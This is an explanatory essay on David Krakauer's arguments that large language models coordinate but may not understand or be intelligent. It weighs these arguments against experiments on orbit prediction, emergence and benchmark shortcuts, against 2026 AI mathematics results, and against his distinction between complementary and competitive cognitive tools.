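# David Krakauer on whether large language models understand

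## Krakauer and the 2023 debate over whether language models understand

David Krakauer is an evolutionary theorist and the president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. In these systems, such as ant colonies, economies and brains, many interacting parts together do things that no single part does. Krakauer studies the evolution of intelligence and stupidity. Since 2023 he has applied this work to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

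An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it on a huge body of text by having it predict a missing piece, usually the next word or word fragment (a "token"). After each prediction, a training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. Developers then usually train the network further to follow instructions. Any grammar, facts or methods of reasoning it has were acquired in training rather than written in by hand. Researchers disagreed sharply in 2022 and 2023 over whether such models can be said to understand, and Krakauer took part both as co-author of a survey of the arguments and as a critic with firm views.

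### Coordination and constructive understanding

In the 2023 Nautilus interview *Does GPT-4 really understand what we're saying?*, Krakauer answered the title question with "yes and no". He began with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who deliberately left meaning out of his theory. Two messages can carry equal amounts of information even if one means a great deal and the other means nothing. Krakauer thinks the word "understanding" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean coordination, as when one person asks for a spoon and another passes it. It can also mean the more demanding constructive understanding, as when a pupil learns some calculus from a teacher and then uses it on a problem the teacher has never mentioned. Krakauer thinks OpenAI's GPT-4 coordinates with its users on a shared meaning but probably does not understand constructively.

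Krakauer illustrates what is missing with a trolley that rolls down a hill towards a cat. Asked what happens next, a person pictures the scene and may ask how smooth the surface is or what kind of wheels the trolley has. The person answers from a small mental model of the physics, which Krakauer says GPT-4 lacks. He allows that a physics model may be implicit in all that text, and that an ingenious researcher might find it there. But he holds that GPT-4 does not use it, and that if a user asked which physics lay behind an answer, GPT-4 would make something up.

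He adds that the training text exceeds what a person could take in over an almost endless number of lifetimes, so people and LLMs cannot be learning in the same way. That is surely right, but a network might still arrive at a usable model of physics after reading an absurd quantity of text. The calculus and trolley examples also raise different questions. An exam can show whether a system can solve an unseen problem, but the exam alone can't show whether the system uses an inner physical model to do so.

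### The paper with Melanie Mitchell

The interview drew on *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023), a paper that Krakauer had just published with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the same institute. Mitchell and Krakauer write that AI researchers agreed, until LLMs appeared, that AI systems did not understand what they processed. Face-recognition software, for example, did not understand that faces belong to bodies, and the odd errors of such systems revealed their lack of understanding.

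Researchers who credit LLMs with understanding point mainly to performance. The conversational ability of Google's LaMDA persuaded one of them that such systems understand a wide range of concepts. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, did well on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with known answers, and PaLM often matched or beat people. Performance also kept improving as the networks and their training data grew, and some researchers concluded that further growth would provide whatever abilities were still missing. One group argued on more theoretical grounds that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and that LLMs capture much of that role from text.

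Their opponents reply that a model trained on text learns the form of language but not its meaning. People know what a tickle is because they have bodies, whereas an LLM can connect the word only to other words. One scholar therefore compares LLMs to libraries or encyclopedias, which store human knowledge but aren't agents. On this view, anyone who sees more in them is showing the Eliza effect, the tendency to attribute a mind to anything that talks. The effect is named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users believed it understood them.

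In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing whether they agreed with a series of contested statements, and published the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Krakauer's remark to Nautilus that "we surveyed AI researchers" suggests that he and Mitchell collected these answers, but they only reported them. The statement concerns what is possible in principle, so a respondent could agree with it and still think that no model of 2022 understood anything. The survey also came before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think of later systems. Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess one another's answers, and found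 that respondents trusted benchmarks far less than they thought their colleagues did.

Mitchell and Krakauer give a good example of the grounds for distrust. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task presents a short argument and two statements, and the test-taker picks the statement that fits. One item argues that felons should have the vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choices are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. The first is correct, because the example supports voting rights for felons only if stealing a car is a felony. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT, an early Google language model, scored 77% on this task, three points below the average for people without training. They also found that certain words in the statements, such as "not",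 helped predict which one was correct, so a model could score well while ignoring the argument. When they rewrote the dataset so that these cues no longer helped, BERT and every other model they tried fell to chance.

Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a system scores well by using accidental patterns in the data instead of the ability the test was meant to measure. The experiment proves that a system can score near human level with none of that ability, but it is weak evidence about models a thousand times BERT's size. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that for models that large, any benchmark may contain correlations too subtle for people to notice. If an undetected correlation can explain any success, no score can count in favour of understanding. They accept this, and ask for new methods that reveal how a system reaches its answers.

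In Mitchell and Krakauer's account, people have concepts, which are inner models of things and situations that include what causes what. They illustrate this with the history of astronomy. Ptolemy tracked the planets with epicycles, which are circles that move along larger circles. Kepler replaced these with ellipses. Newton then derived the ellipses from a single law of gravity, which also covers falling apples and the tides. The description became shorter, and Newton's version also gave the cause. This kind of understanding needs little data and a simple model with clear causes. Someone who has it can work out what would happen if things were different, test the idea by intervening, and explain it to somebody else. Mitchell and Krakauer thought the LLMs of 2023 lacked these abilities, apart from "limited sparks".

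Mitchell and Krakauer nevertheless leave the main questions open. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in an LLM, because links between words can never be links between words and the world? Or do LLMs, even without physical experience, form something like human concepts, and do larger ones form better concepts? If they form none, could correlations on this scale serve the same purpose, or achieve things that people cannot? In that case, they remark, "spurious" and "shortcut" might no longer be the right words for these correlations. They lean towards the view that there are several kinds of understanding, and mention AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as possible cases of a non-human kind. On this view, LLMs would suit problems that require enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, and human intelligence would suit those where knowledge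 is scarce and causes are strong.

Krakauer's own statements are less open than the paper. In the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of the paper, he likened LLMs to a big library and an abacus, and warned against confusing possession of such a tool with understanding. He told Nautilus that the story that LLMs have rediscovered human reasoning is "demonstrably false". Yet whether GPT-4 works from a physics model is one instance of the question about concepts that the paper leaves open. The library comparison goes further, because it rests on the assumption that an LLM is the wrong kind of thing to understand. Mitchell, reviewing a book on AI in 2025, observed that it would be strange to say the Library of Congress understands its books. That would be strange, but the comparison will persuade only those who already think an LLM is like a library, and a library, unlike an LLM, does not compose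 answers to questions that none of its books contains.

### A test with planetary orbits

Experimenters can check whether a network that learns to predict also forms a causal model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this using the same example of Kepler and Newton. They simulated ten million solar systems of one to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, with 109 million weights on these records to predict the next position, much as an LLM predicts the next token. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

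Vafa and colleagues then examined what the network had learned. In Newton's mechanics, everything follows from the state of the system, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had learned this should rely on the state when it faces a new task with few examples. A learner's tendency to favour certain guesses where its data run out is called inductive bias. To test for it, the researchers built 100 small datasets whose answers depended only on the state, trained a copy of the network on each, and compared the predictions. The copies often gave different answers for orbits in very similar states and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

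Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on gravity directly. Newton's law makes the force between two bodies proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from a much larger set of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression on its predictions, searching for the formula that best reproduced them. Five samples of the predictions produced five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a control, they applied the same procedure to a simple program with access to the true state, and the regression produced Newton's law all five times.

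So a network can predict almost perfectly without the causal model that Krakauer's trolley example requires. But this network was tiny compared with an LLM and was trained only on coordinates, whereas an LLM's training data includes physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small trial with three commercial models from mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 observations of a planet's coordinates, along with ten true force values, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt did not identify the values as forces. The trial therefore shows that the models failed to recognise a force in unlabelled numbers, but it did not test how well they reason about forces when the numbers are labelled. All three models are also well behind those of late 2026.

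The conclusion has changed even for the small transformer. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure largely to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded space. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without reliable distances it could not learn an inverse-square law. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as plain numbers instead and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from accumulating. Then they varied how many past positions the network received. With a hundred, they could read the dimensions of the elliptical orbit off its internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998). With only two, they could read off the gravitational force (R² about 0.999, compared with roughly 0.9 with a hundred).

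This result refutes any claim that a transformer cannot hold a Newtonian model. It gives less support to the idea that such models arise by themselves, because the researchers had to impose the short memory that produced the Newtonian model. The network with the long memory, which learned a Keplerian model, predicted better, so an engineer who cared only about accuracy would have kept that one. Decoding a force from a network's activity is also a weaker test than the one Vafa and colleagues set, which was whether the network would use the force in a new task.

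### What would count as understanding

Part of the disagreement is over what "understand" means. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues from psychology, philosophy and computer science, describes two hypothetical programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², ignores air resistance and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with test performance will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who looks for inner structure will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. If the test then includes a time missing from the table, EQUATION also performs better, since LOOK-UP has no answer to return.

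Chen and colleagues call these the ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding. A theorist may add to either one a requirement for the right causal history, such as contact with the thing understood, or for subjective experience. Krakauer's argument draws on all four. His spoon and calculus examples concern ability, and his trolley example concerns an inner model. His complaint that GPT-4 has been exposed only to text concerns history, and his remark that people map "that's painful" onto a sensation concerns experience. Evidence on one point may not bear on the others. If a machine proved a new theorem, for example, that would be evidence of mathematical ability but not of the capacity to feel pain.

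Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models* that critics are mistaken to look for "real" understanding. They count Mitchell and Krakauer among those critics, though milder than most. They argue that nobody observes understanding directly, in people or in machines, and that we attribute it because doing so helps us predict behaviour. If a woman runs towards a bus stop, we suppose that she wants to catch the bus and expect her to wave at the driver. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. Van Dijk and colleagues see good reason to say that an LLM knows one thing and confuses two others when this helps a user. But they accept that engineers landing a rover on Mars do better by modelling it physically than by attributing mental states to it, and that scientists may reject mental vocabulary for LLMs if it fits badly with their other theories.

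The argument works well against the tickle. It is weaker against the calculus, where Krakauer asks only for behaviour, and the trolley, where the answer depends on internals that researchers can partly inspect. Van Dijk and colleagues themselves rely on such inspections, citing one in which researchers recovered the state of a game board from the activity of a network trained on lists of moves. Vafa and colleagues later trained networks on Othello and had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. The networks had kept enough information about the board to name a legal move, but often not the full position.

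LLMs can also fail the pragmatic test. Mitchell (2026) points out in *Jagged Intelligence* that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, whereas AI tools may excel at one problem and fail at another much like it. A user who credits an LLM with understanding because it solved the first problem will then wrongly expect it to solve the second.

The evidence on the calculus has changed considerably since 2023. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, which had been open for 60 years. The model supplied the main logical step, and leading mathematicians verified it. By Krakauer's criterion of applying what one has learned to an unseen problem, current models show constructive understanding in at least one demanding field. His "probably not" may have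 been a fair judgment of GPT-4, but it is out of date as a judgment of LLMs in general.

Mitchell does not quite draw that conclusion. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a podcast episode recorded in July, she discussed another of Paul Erdős's problems that AI had recently solved, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. She called the solution creative because it joined two parts of mathematics in a new way. Five years earlier, she had said that such machines could not transfer their skill to a new domain, giving the example of a program that had to relearn an Atari game if someone moved the paddle a few pixels. She now doubts that "transfer" means much for a model that has trained on nearly everything, especially in mathematics. It is fair to caution that these problems may not have been far from the training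 data, but the solutions were new, and human mathematicians also build on what they have read.

She continues to describe AI as an alien intelligence, and she wants researchers to study it as psychologists study infants and animals. She warns of mistakes like the one made with Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do sums, tapping out the answers. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst hid the questioner from view, the horse failed, because it had been reading faces. She also cites an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams even when researchers withheld the diagrams. She proposes six principles, which include running control experiments of this kind, varying the test items, probing the inside of the system and publishing failures.

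She would like to know how much reasoning text the model produced to get the Erdős result, how many wrong paths it took, and how it identified the right one. The result reminds her of a discovery program by Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred, after which a person had to pick out the few good ones. Krakauer would also care about the number of wrong paths, since he measures intelligence by how much a solver can achieve with little.

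## Why he says language models are capable but not intelligent

Krakauer defined intelligence by economy of effort before LLMs existed, so he did not devise the definition to exclude them. In Nautilus' *Ingenious* (2015), an interview from the year he became president of the Santa Fe Institute, he described intelligence as finding very simple solutions to complex problems. In his example, a person who twists a Rubik's Cube at random is ignorant and would need many lifetimes to solve it. A person who only ever turns one face is stupid, because that will never work. An intelligent person uses a set of rules that guarantees a solution within a fixed number of moves.

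Krakauer now describes intelligence as doing "more with less". The Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) explains this as solving novel problems with limited information, and reports his view that current AI does less with more. He contrasts intelligence with capability, which is success at a task regardless of the method or resources used.

### The library, the exam and the car

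Krakauer defended the definition in an interview with the writer Ian Leslie, published as *FLASHPOINTS #12* (2023), partly by drawing on the history of IQ tests. He said the early tests were full of factual questions, such as who was the second prime minister of Britain. Psychologists realised that they were measuring knowledge, and turned to puzzles such as Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Krakauer thinks people who call LLMs smart are making the same mistake, and that a fair test would somehow restrict what the model knows.

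But intelligence tests have measured more than reasoning since Alfred Binet's first test in 1905, which included tasks such as repeating digits and comparing weights. The widely used Wechsler tests still ask about vocabulary and general knowledge. Psychologists do, however, distinguish "fluid" intelligence, or reasoning about unfamiliar problems, from "crystallised" intelligence, or learned knowledge and skill. Krakauer in effect reserves the word "intelligence" for the fluid kind.

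He also told Leslie that a pupil who looks up the answers in an exam is a cheat, whereas we call an LLM intelligent for doing the same with every library in the world. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he said that an exam taken in a dark cave with a pencil would reveal a candidate's ability, but one taken in a library with a search engine would not. This is a good objection to tests whose answers are already in print, but it does not apply to a problem that nobody has solved. An LLM without a search tool also can't look up answers during a test, so it is more like a pupil who read the whole library beforehand and then took the exam without it.

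To argue that LLMs' abilities are narrow, Krakauer said that calling an LLM more intelligent than a person is like calling a car a faster runner. A Formula One car is faster than a person on an even surface, but it can't climb stairs. Researchers can test whether LLMs have similar limits, and where.

In that interview, Krakauer also complains that LLMs lack rules. He thinks they resemble a catalogue of every planet's position for the last thousand years, whereas Newton's laws fit on one page and give the positions for all time. LLMs, in his view, have a vast store of other people's experience but no principles to test it against, so they don't check whether an answer would break the second law of thermodynamics. That was a reasonable description of a chatbot in 2023. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these often include such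 checks.

More recently he has divided intelligence into inference, representation and strategy, which roughly mean drawing conclusions, encoding a problem in a useful form, and choosing what to do. In the abstract of his talk *Life, Intelligence, and the Many Worlds of Problem-Solving Matter* (2026), he says that intelligent systems recruit different forms of matter to extend all three. According to The Generalist's *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), he believes LLMs lack one of the three, but his arguments differ on which one. On The Jim Rutt Show he doubted that such massive models are open-ended in strategy the way chess and Go are, where a few rules allow endless play. His main scientific paper on the subject is mostly about representation.

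### What counts as emergence

David Krakauer wrote *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) with Mitchell and John W. Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University. They wrote it because AI researchers had begun to call abilities "emergent" when they appeared suddenly and unexpectedly in larger models, or when nobody had trained for them. Mitchell herself was surprised by the models, and said on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that she "never would've dreamed" how far training on human-made data would go. But the paper uses "emergence" only for a change in the system, not for an observer's surprise.

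Krakauer and colleagues use a fluid as their main example. A glass of water holds about 10²⁵ molecules. Predicting its flow molecule by molecule would require the position and momentum of each one, or six numbers per molecule. Fluid dynamics instead uses a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. This is called coarse-graining, which means replacing many details with a few summary quantities that still predict what happens. For them, emergence is a reorganisation of a system, sudden or gradual, that makes such a shorter description possible.

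They list five conditions and say the term typically applies when at least some of them hold. They find some evidence for each condition in neural networks, though not always in LLMs.

| Condition | Meaning | Evidence they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more of the same parts produces a new organisation with a shorter description | A language model whose error fell sharply as it formed an internal structure for syntax |
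| Criticality | The system reorganises abruptly, as water does when it freezes | A convolutional network, a type often used for images, whose weights took on a new statistical pattern just as its test error peaked |
| Compression | The system builds a compact internal model and uses it | OthelloGPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements that combine to describe the data | Units that stand for abstractions in some transformers |
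| Generalisation | Abilities gained on one task help with different tasks | LLMs that extend numerical series from physical systems without further training |

It is hard to tell whether an LLM's abilities are emergent because of where its structure comes from. In physics and chemistry, simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed its silicon and oxygen atoms to do that. The paper calls this "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains, economies and LLMs are "knowledge-in" systems, which extract facts and rules from a complex environment and adjust each part individually. An impressive ability in such a system may simply be what the training put there. Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence, as a flock of birds does, but an observer has to find the coarse-grained mechanism inside the system because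 behaviour alone is not enough evidence.

A jump in test scores is therefore not enough to show emergence. If a program does nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop, its performance jumps from zero to perfect at that point, but nobody would say that anything had emerged.

The jump may not even be real. Krakauer and colleagues cite a benchmark of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters (another word for weights) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such leaps often come from the way researchers mark the test. Assume that an answer has three digits, that the model gets each digit right with probability p, and that the digits are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

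p × p × p = p³.

If the model gets each of an answer's three digits right independently with probability p, it needs p to be about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93 to score 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers. Per tenfold increase in size, the whole-answer score rose about three times as fast in the second step as in the first, while p rose a little more slowly. The score rises abruptly because it is p cubed. This is only an illustration, because carrying means real digits are not independent, and some sums have four digits. Other researchers have questioned how widely the explanation applies, and a user who needs correct sums will care about the 80%, not p.

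OthelloGPT, one of the networks that learned to represent a game board from lists of moves alone, is a better candidate. Krakauer and colleagues accept that such a representation would count as a compact internal model, but they withhold the label for two reasons. One later study described the supposed model as a big "bag of heuristics", which would make it less compact than it looked. They also say there is only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose its moves. That second reason seems too harsh, because when Li and colleagues edited the board state inside the network in the original experiments, its predicted moves changed to suit the edited board.

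### From capability to intelligence

Even a truly emergent capability would not make an LLM intelligent by the paper's standard. It defines intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy. One coarse-graining is the inverse-square law, which physicists carried, with small changes, from gravity to electric charge and sound. A calculator contains efficient methods for many functions, but it cannot connect them or adapt one into another. Krakauer and colleagues write that a gifted mathematician is closer to an analogy-making system and is usually a rather poor calculator. As evidence that LLMs lack the economy of coarse-grainings, they quote Anthropic researchers who traced the steps inside one of the company's models and found massive complexity even in simple cases.

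The calculator is an awkward example for Krakauer because it would count as brilliant at arithmetic if intelligence only meant doing much with little. It fails his test because it is narrow. His definition therefore depends heavily on breadth, which LLMs have and calculators lack. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), Mitchell objects that even this breadth is too little, because cognitive scientists mean something "much broader than just solving tasks". That broader sense, as the article describes it, includes learning quickly from other people and acting in the physical world. This objection is separate from the one about inefficiency, since a system could become efficient and still lack these abilities, or the reverse.

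The paper's most specific claim about human intelligence concerns learning from verbal instruction. In the experiments it cites, monkeys and people learned two sets of arbitrary pairings between symbols, each forming a hidden context. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of neural activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that let them infer which context they were in. But a person could form the same pattern within minutes of being told the rule. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated this "instruction-mediated emergence" in an LLM.

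That will surprise anyone who has used a chatbot. If a user explains an invented rule in one sentence, a good model will apply it at once. This is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. It changes the activity inside the network but not the weights, and activity is also what the paper examined in the brain. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning of Representations*) assigned familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" to places on an invented grid and showed an LLM long sequences of moves between neighbouring words. As the sequence grew, the model's internal representations of the words shifted to match the grid's layout.

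This is close to what the paper says is missing, though the model learned the grid from many examples and not from a sentence. A person who has understood a rule can use it the next day, whereas an LLM loses it when the conversation ends unless some other system stores it. The claim is therefore reasonable if it means that a single explanation can't change an LLM lastingly, but wrong if it means that LLMs can't reorganise their internal representations without retraining.

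### Arithmetic and the appetite for data

On The Jim Rutt Show in 2023, Krakauer said that GPT-4 was worse at elementary arithmetic than the HP-35, a 1972 pocket calculator with about a kilobyte of memory. The comparison was fair at the time, since GPT-4 without tools often got long multiplications wrong, but it can't be used to judge current models. Chandra and colleagues (2026) report in *TheoPhysEval* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, at an average cost of under $3. Each calculation would take an expert up to about a day.

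Krakauer expected developers to connect LLMs to calculators, and argued that a system that uses a tool for arithmetic has not learned arithmetic. People use calculators too, though many could do the sums without one. His comparison is stronger as a point about waste, because an LLM that adds two numbers unaided performs billions of operations, while a calculator needs very few.

He made a similar argument about data. He put a human language learner's training set at 1.5 megabytes and an LLM's at hundreds of gigabytes, a difference of about five orders of magnitude. He named no source, but the number matches the one in the title of a 2019 paper by Mollica and Piantadosi, *Humans Store About 1.5 Megabytes of Information During Language Acquisition*. They estimated how much information an adult English speaker has stored, most of it the meanings of words, not how much a child hears.

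A child hears far more than that. Researchers who train models on child-sized amounts of language often assume that a child hears 100 million words in roughly the first 13 years, or about half a gigabyte of plain text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or some 2,000 times as many words. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 100,000 times as many words. Krakauer's five orders of magnitude are therefore about right for Llama 3, but only by luck. The comparison also leaves out that a child sees, touches and is corrected, and that an LLM learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages along with English.

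Krakauer also mentioned a study of the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell lives or dies according to a simple rule about its eight neighbours. Neural networks were poor at learning the rule from examples, and did better when they were much larger than the rule requires. He concluded that networks encode things at much greater length than people would. But the study used small networks trained from scratch, whereas an LLM can write down the rule because its training data included it.

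### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics should be a good test of "more with less", since Krakauer takes the mathematician as his model of intelligence. In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, about a result found with the AI model Fable. According to the conjecture, if a map built from polynomials stretches or shrinks volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, other polynomials can undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

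This is hard to fit into the role that Krakauer and colleagues foresee for LLMs. They suggest that many problems may have only brute-force solutions, and that LLMs will be extraordinarily useful for those problems. In this case the answer was short, and a blind search would probably have missed it. Something in the model, or in its work with its users, narrowed the search.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. *Understanding AI* reported that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its length, compared with Newton's single page, made it look like a better case for Krakauer, but five days later there was a version of 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter.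 The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer.

The length of the first version is therefore a poor guide to the length of the underlying argument. Human proofs can also be enormous. The classification of finite simple groups takes up more than 10,000 pages. Krakauer might reasonably reply that shortening the proof was the more intelligent act, since he thinks of science as compression. If so, Claude should get credit for whatever part of the shortening it did.

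The length of an answer also doesn't show how much effort it took to find. ARC-AGI, a test devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, tries to measure learning from few examples. Each task shows a handful of coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape that LLMs would never be truly intelligent, though other approaches to AI might be. Late in 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% on the first edition of the test, at an estimated $4,500 per task. Krakauer would have predicted much the same result, a high score that took extravagant resources. A year later the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per task, a reduction in cost by a factor of nearly 400.

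Krakauer needs to say what the "less" refers to. If it is the product, the Jacobian counterexample does well. If it is the effort spent on each problem, AI systems were wasteful but are quickly becoming less so. If it is the resources used in training, they do very badly, and they got worse from GPT-3 to Llama 3. But someone who counts an LLM's training should also count what went into a human brain, including several billion years of evolution. Krakauer accepts that children may start with strong innate aptitudes for language, and the emergence paper concedes that evolution never selected LLMs for efficiency.

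Krakauer has even offered a way to see the training as simple. On The Jim Rutt Show, he described a principle he calls "meta-Occam", after Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler explanation. In some sciences, a simple process produces complex objects. Natural selection takes only a few sentences to state, yet it produces animals as complex as elephants. Krakauer counts machine learning as another such process, with a short recipe and an immensely complicated result. By that standard, an LLM's size is not an argument against it.

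## Tools that teach a skill and tools that replace it

LLMs may change how well their users think, whether or not they are intelligent in Krakauer's sense of doing more with less. Krakauer worried about software's effect on thinking long before ChatGPT. In a 2016 essay for Nautilus, he argued that human intelligence has been partly artificial at least since people carved records of their debts into rock. He thought people should ask how their tools are changing them.

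### The astrolabe and the aggressive app

Krakauer took the idea of a cognitive artifact from the design researcher Donald Norman. Norman defined it in 1991 as a device made to keep, display or work on information so as to represent something (quoted in Giardino 2025, *Cognitive Artifacts*). A map of a city fits this definition, but a spade doesn't, because it doesn't represent anything.

Krakauer's main example is the astrolabe, an instrument for identifying stars and planets and working out their motions. Chaucer wrote a treatise on it for his son in 1391. Krakauer says sailors took one to sea in place of a library, charts and a mathematician, because it combined memory, search and calculation. Other tools mainly do one of these jobs. A list stores information, a chessboard helps a player search through possible moves, and a slide rule calculates. In Krakauer's view, phone apps only repeat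 the astrolabe's three functions.

Krakauer then divides these tools by whether their users keep a skill when the tool is gone. He calls the abacus a complementary artifact because an expert can put it away and calculate with imagined beads. A pocket calculator is a competitive artifact, since someone who loses it is no better at arithmetic than before. He draws the same contrast between maps, which cartographers memorise, and GPS.

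This distinction can be tested by measuring a person's skill before they use the tool (S₀) and again after it is taken away (S₁). The tool is complementary if S₁ is higher than S₀, and competitive if it helped while in use but S₁ is no higher than S₀. Performance with the tool doesn't show which kind it is, since both kinds improve it.

Some evidence supports the contrast between maps and GPS. An article from NEPC, an education policy centre in Colorado, describes a brain-scanning study in which people navigated a virtual version of London streets they had walked. Activity in the hippocampus rose at complicated junctions when they chose their own route, but not when they followed GPS directions. The neuroscientists Louisa Dahmani and Veronique Bohbot linked GPS use to a decline in drivers' spatial memory over three years, though they retested only 13 drivers.

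Krakauer wrote that he feared "an aggressive App, imperfect and partial", that reduces people's autonomy, such as a GPS app that replaces the sense of direction or a health tracker that picks dinner from the menu. He said he did not fear HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. He compared people who let algorithms recommend everything to the lotus eaters in the *Odyssey*, who ate a delicious plant and stopped wanting to go home.

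He now counts LLMs among the competitive tools. According to the summary of his interview with The Generalist, released on 23 September 2025, he considers the decline of thinking a greater threat from AI than extinction. The summary attributes the decline to addictive, low-quality information, and The Generalist's list of topics also includes overreliance. The before-and-after test can detect how overreliance affects a particular skill, but it is of little use for judging the quality of what people read.

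### Does it matter if a skill disappears?

The philosopher John Danaher examined the essay in an article carried by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He found the argument evocative but vague, and reconstructed it roughly as follows:

1. Complementary artifacts are good for us, and competitive ones are bad for us, or could be.
2. We are making more and more competitive artifacts.
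3. We are therefore making a world that will be bad for us, or could be.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Danaher thinks the harm is dependence, which weakens people's control over their own lives. But he assumes that dependence becomes harmful only beyond some point, because people should be glad to hand over some tasks.

Danaher also doubts that there are just two classes, and suspects that artifacts range from those that improve the mind to those that replace part of it. Pen and paper fit neither class well. He thinks much better with them than without, and never outgrows the need for them, yet they don't do his thinking for him. He compares the abacus to training wheels, which a cyclist eventually removes, and wants a separate category for tools that people keep using as partners. Krakauer's test can't identify that category, because it measures only the ability that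 remains when the tool is gone.

The Canadian fantasy author R. Scott Bakker made a more basic objection, which Danaher discusses at length. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Readers did stop memorising long poems, but hardly anyone now regrets the invention of writing. Bakker says Plato could not foresee how writing would change the mental tasks people face, and that Krakauer likewise cannot foresee what AI will do. The distinction between complementary and competitive tools therefore has "no reliable evaluative force".

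Norman had already argued that artifacts change the task rather than the mind's abilities. A person with a to-do list has to write it, keep it and look at it, which is different work from remembering. If Norman is right, a fall in one skill may come with a rise in another that nobody measured.

Danaher accepts much of this but denies that the history of writing should reassure anyone. Earlier tools left people other mental work to do, but if machines become better at all of it, people may have none left to turn to. He suggests that people could be like flightless birds on an island that no predator has reached yet. He adds, following the philosopher Evan Selinger, that some acts, such as sending a partner a loving message, lose their value when a machine performs them.

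Bakker is right that losing a skill is not always bad, but the test can still show whether the skill was lost. The loss matters most when the skill is a step towards another one, as fractions are towards algebra, or when a person has to check the tool's work or take over from it. Researchers have studied both situations.

### Pupils with a chatbot

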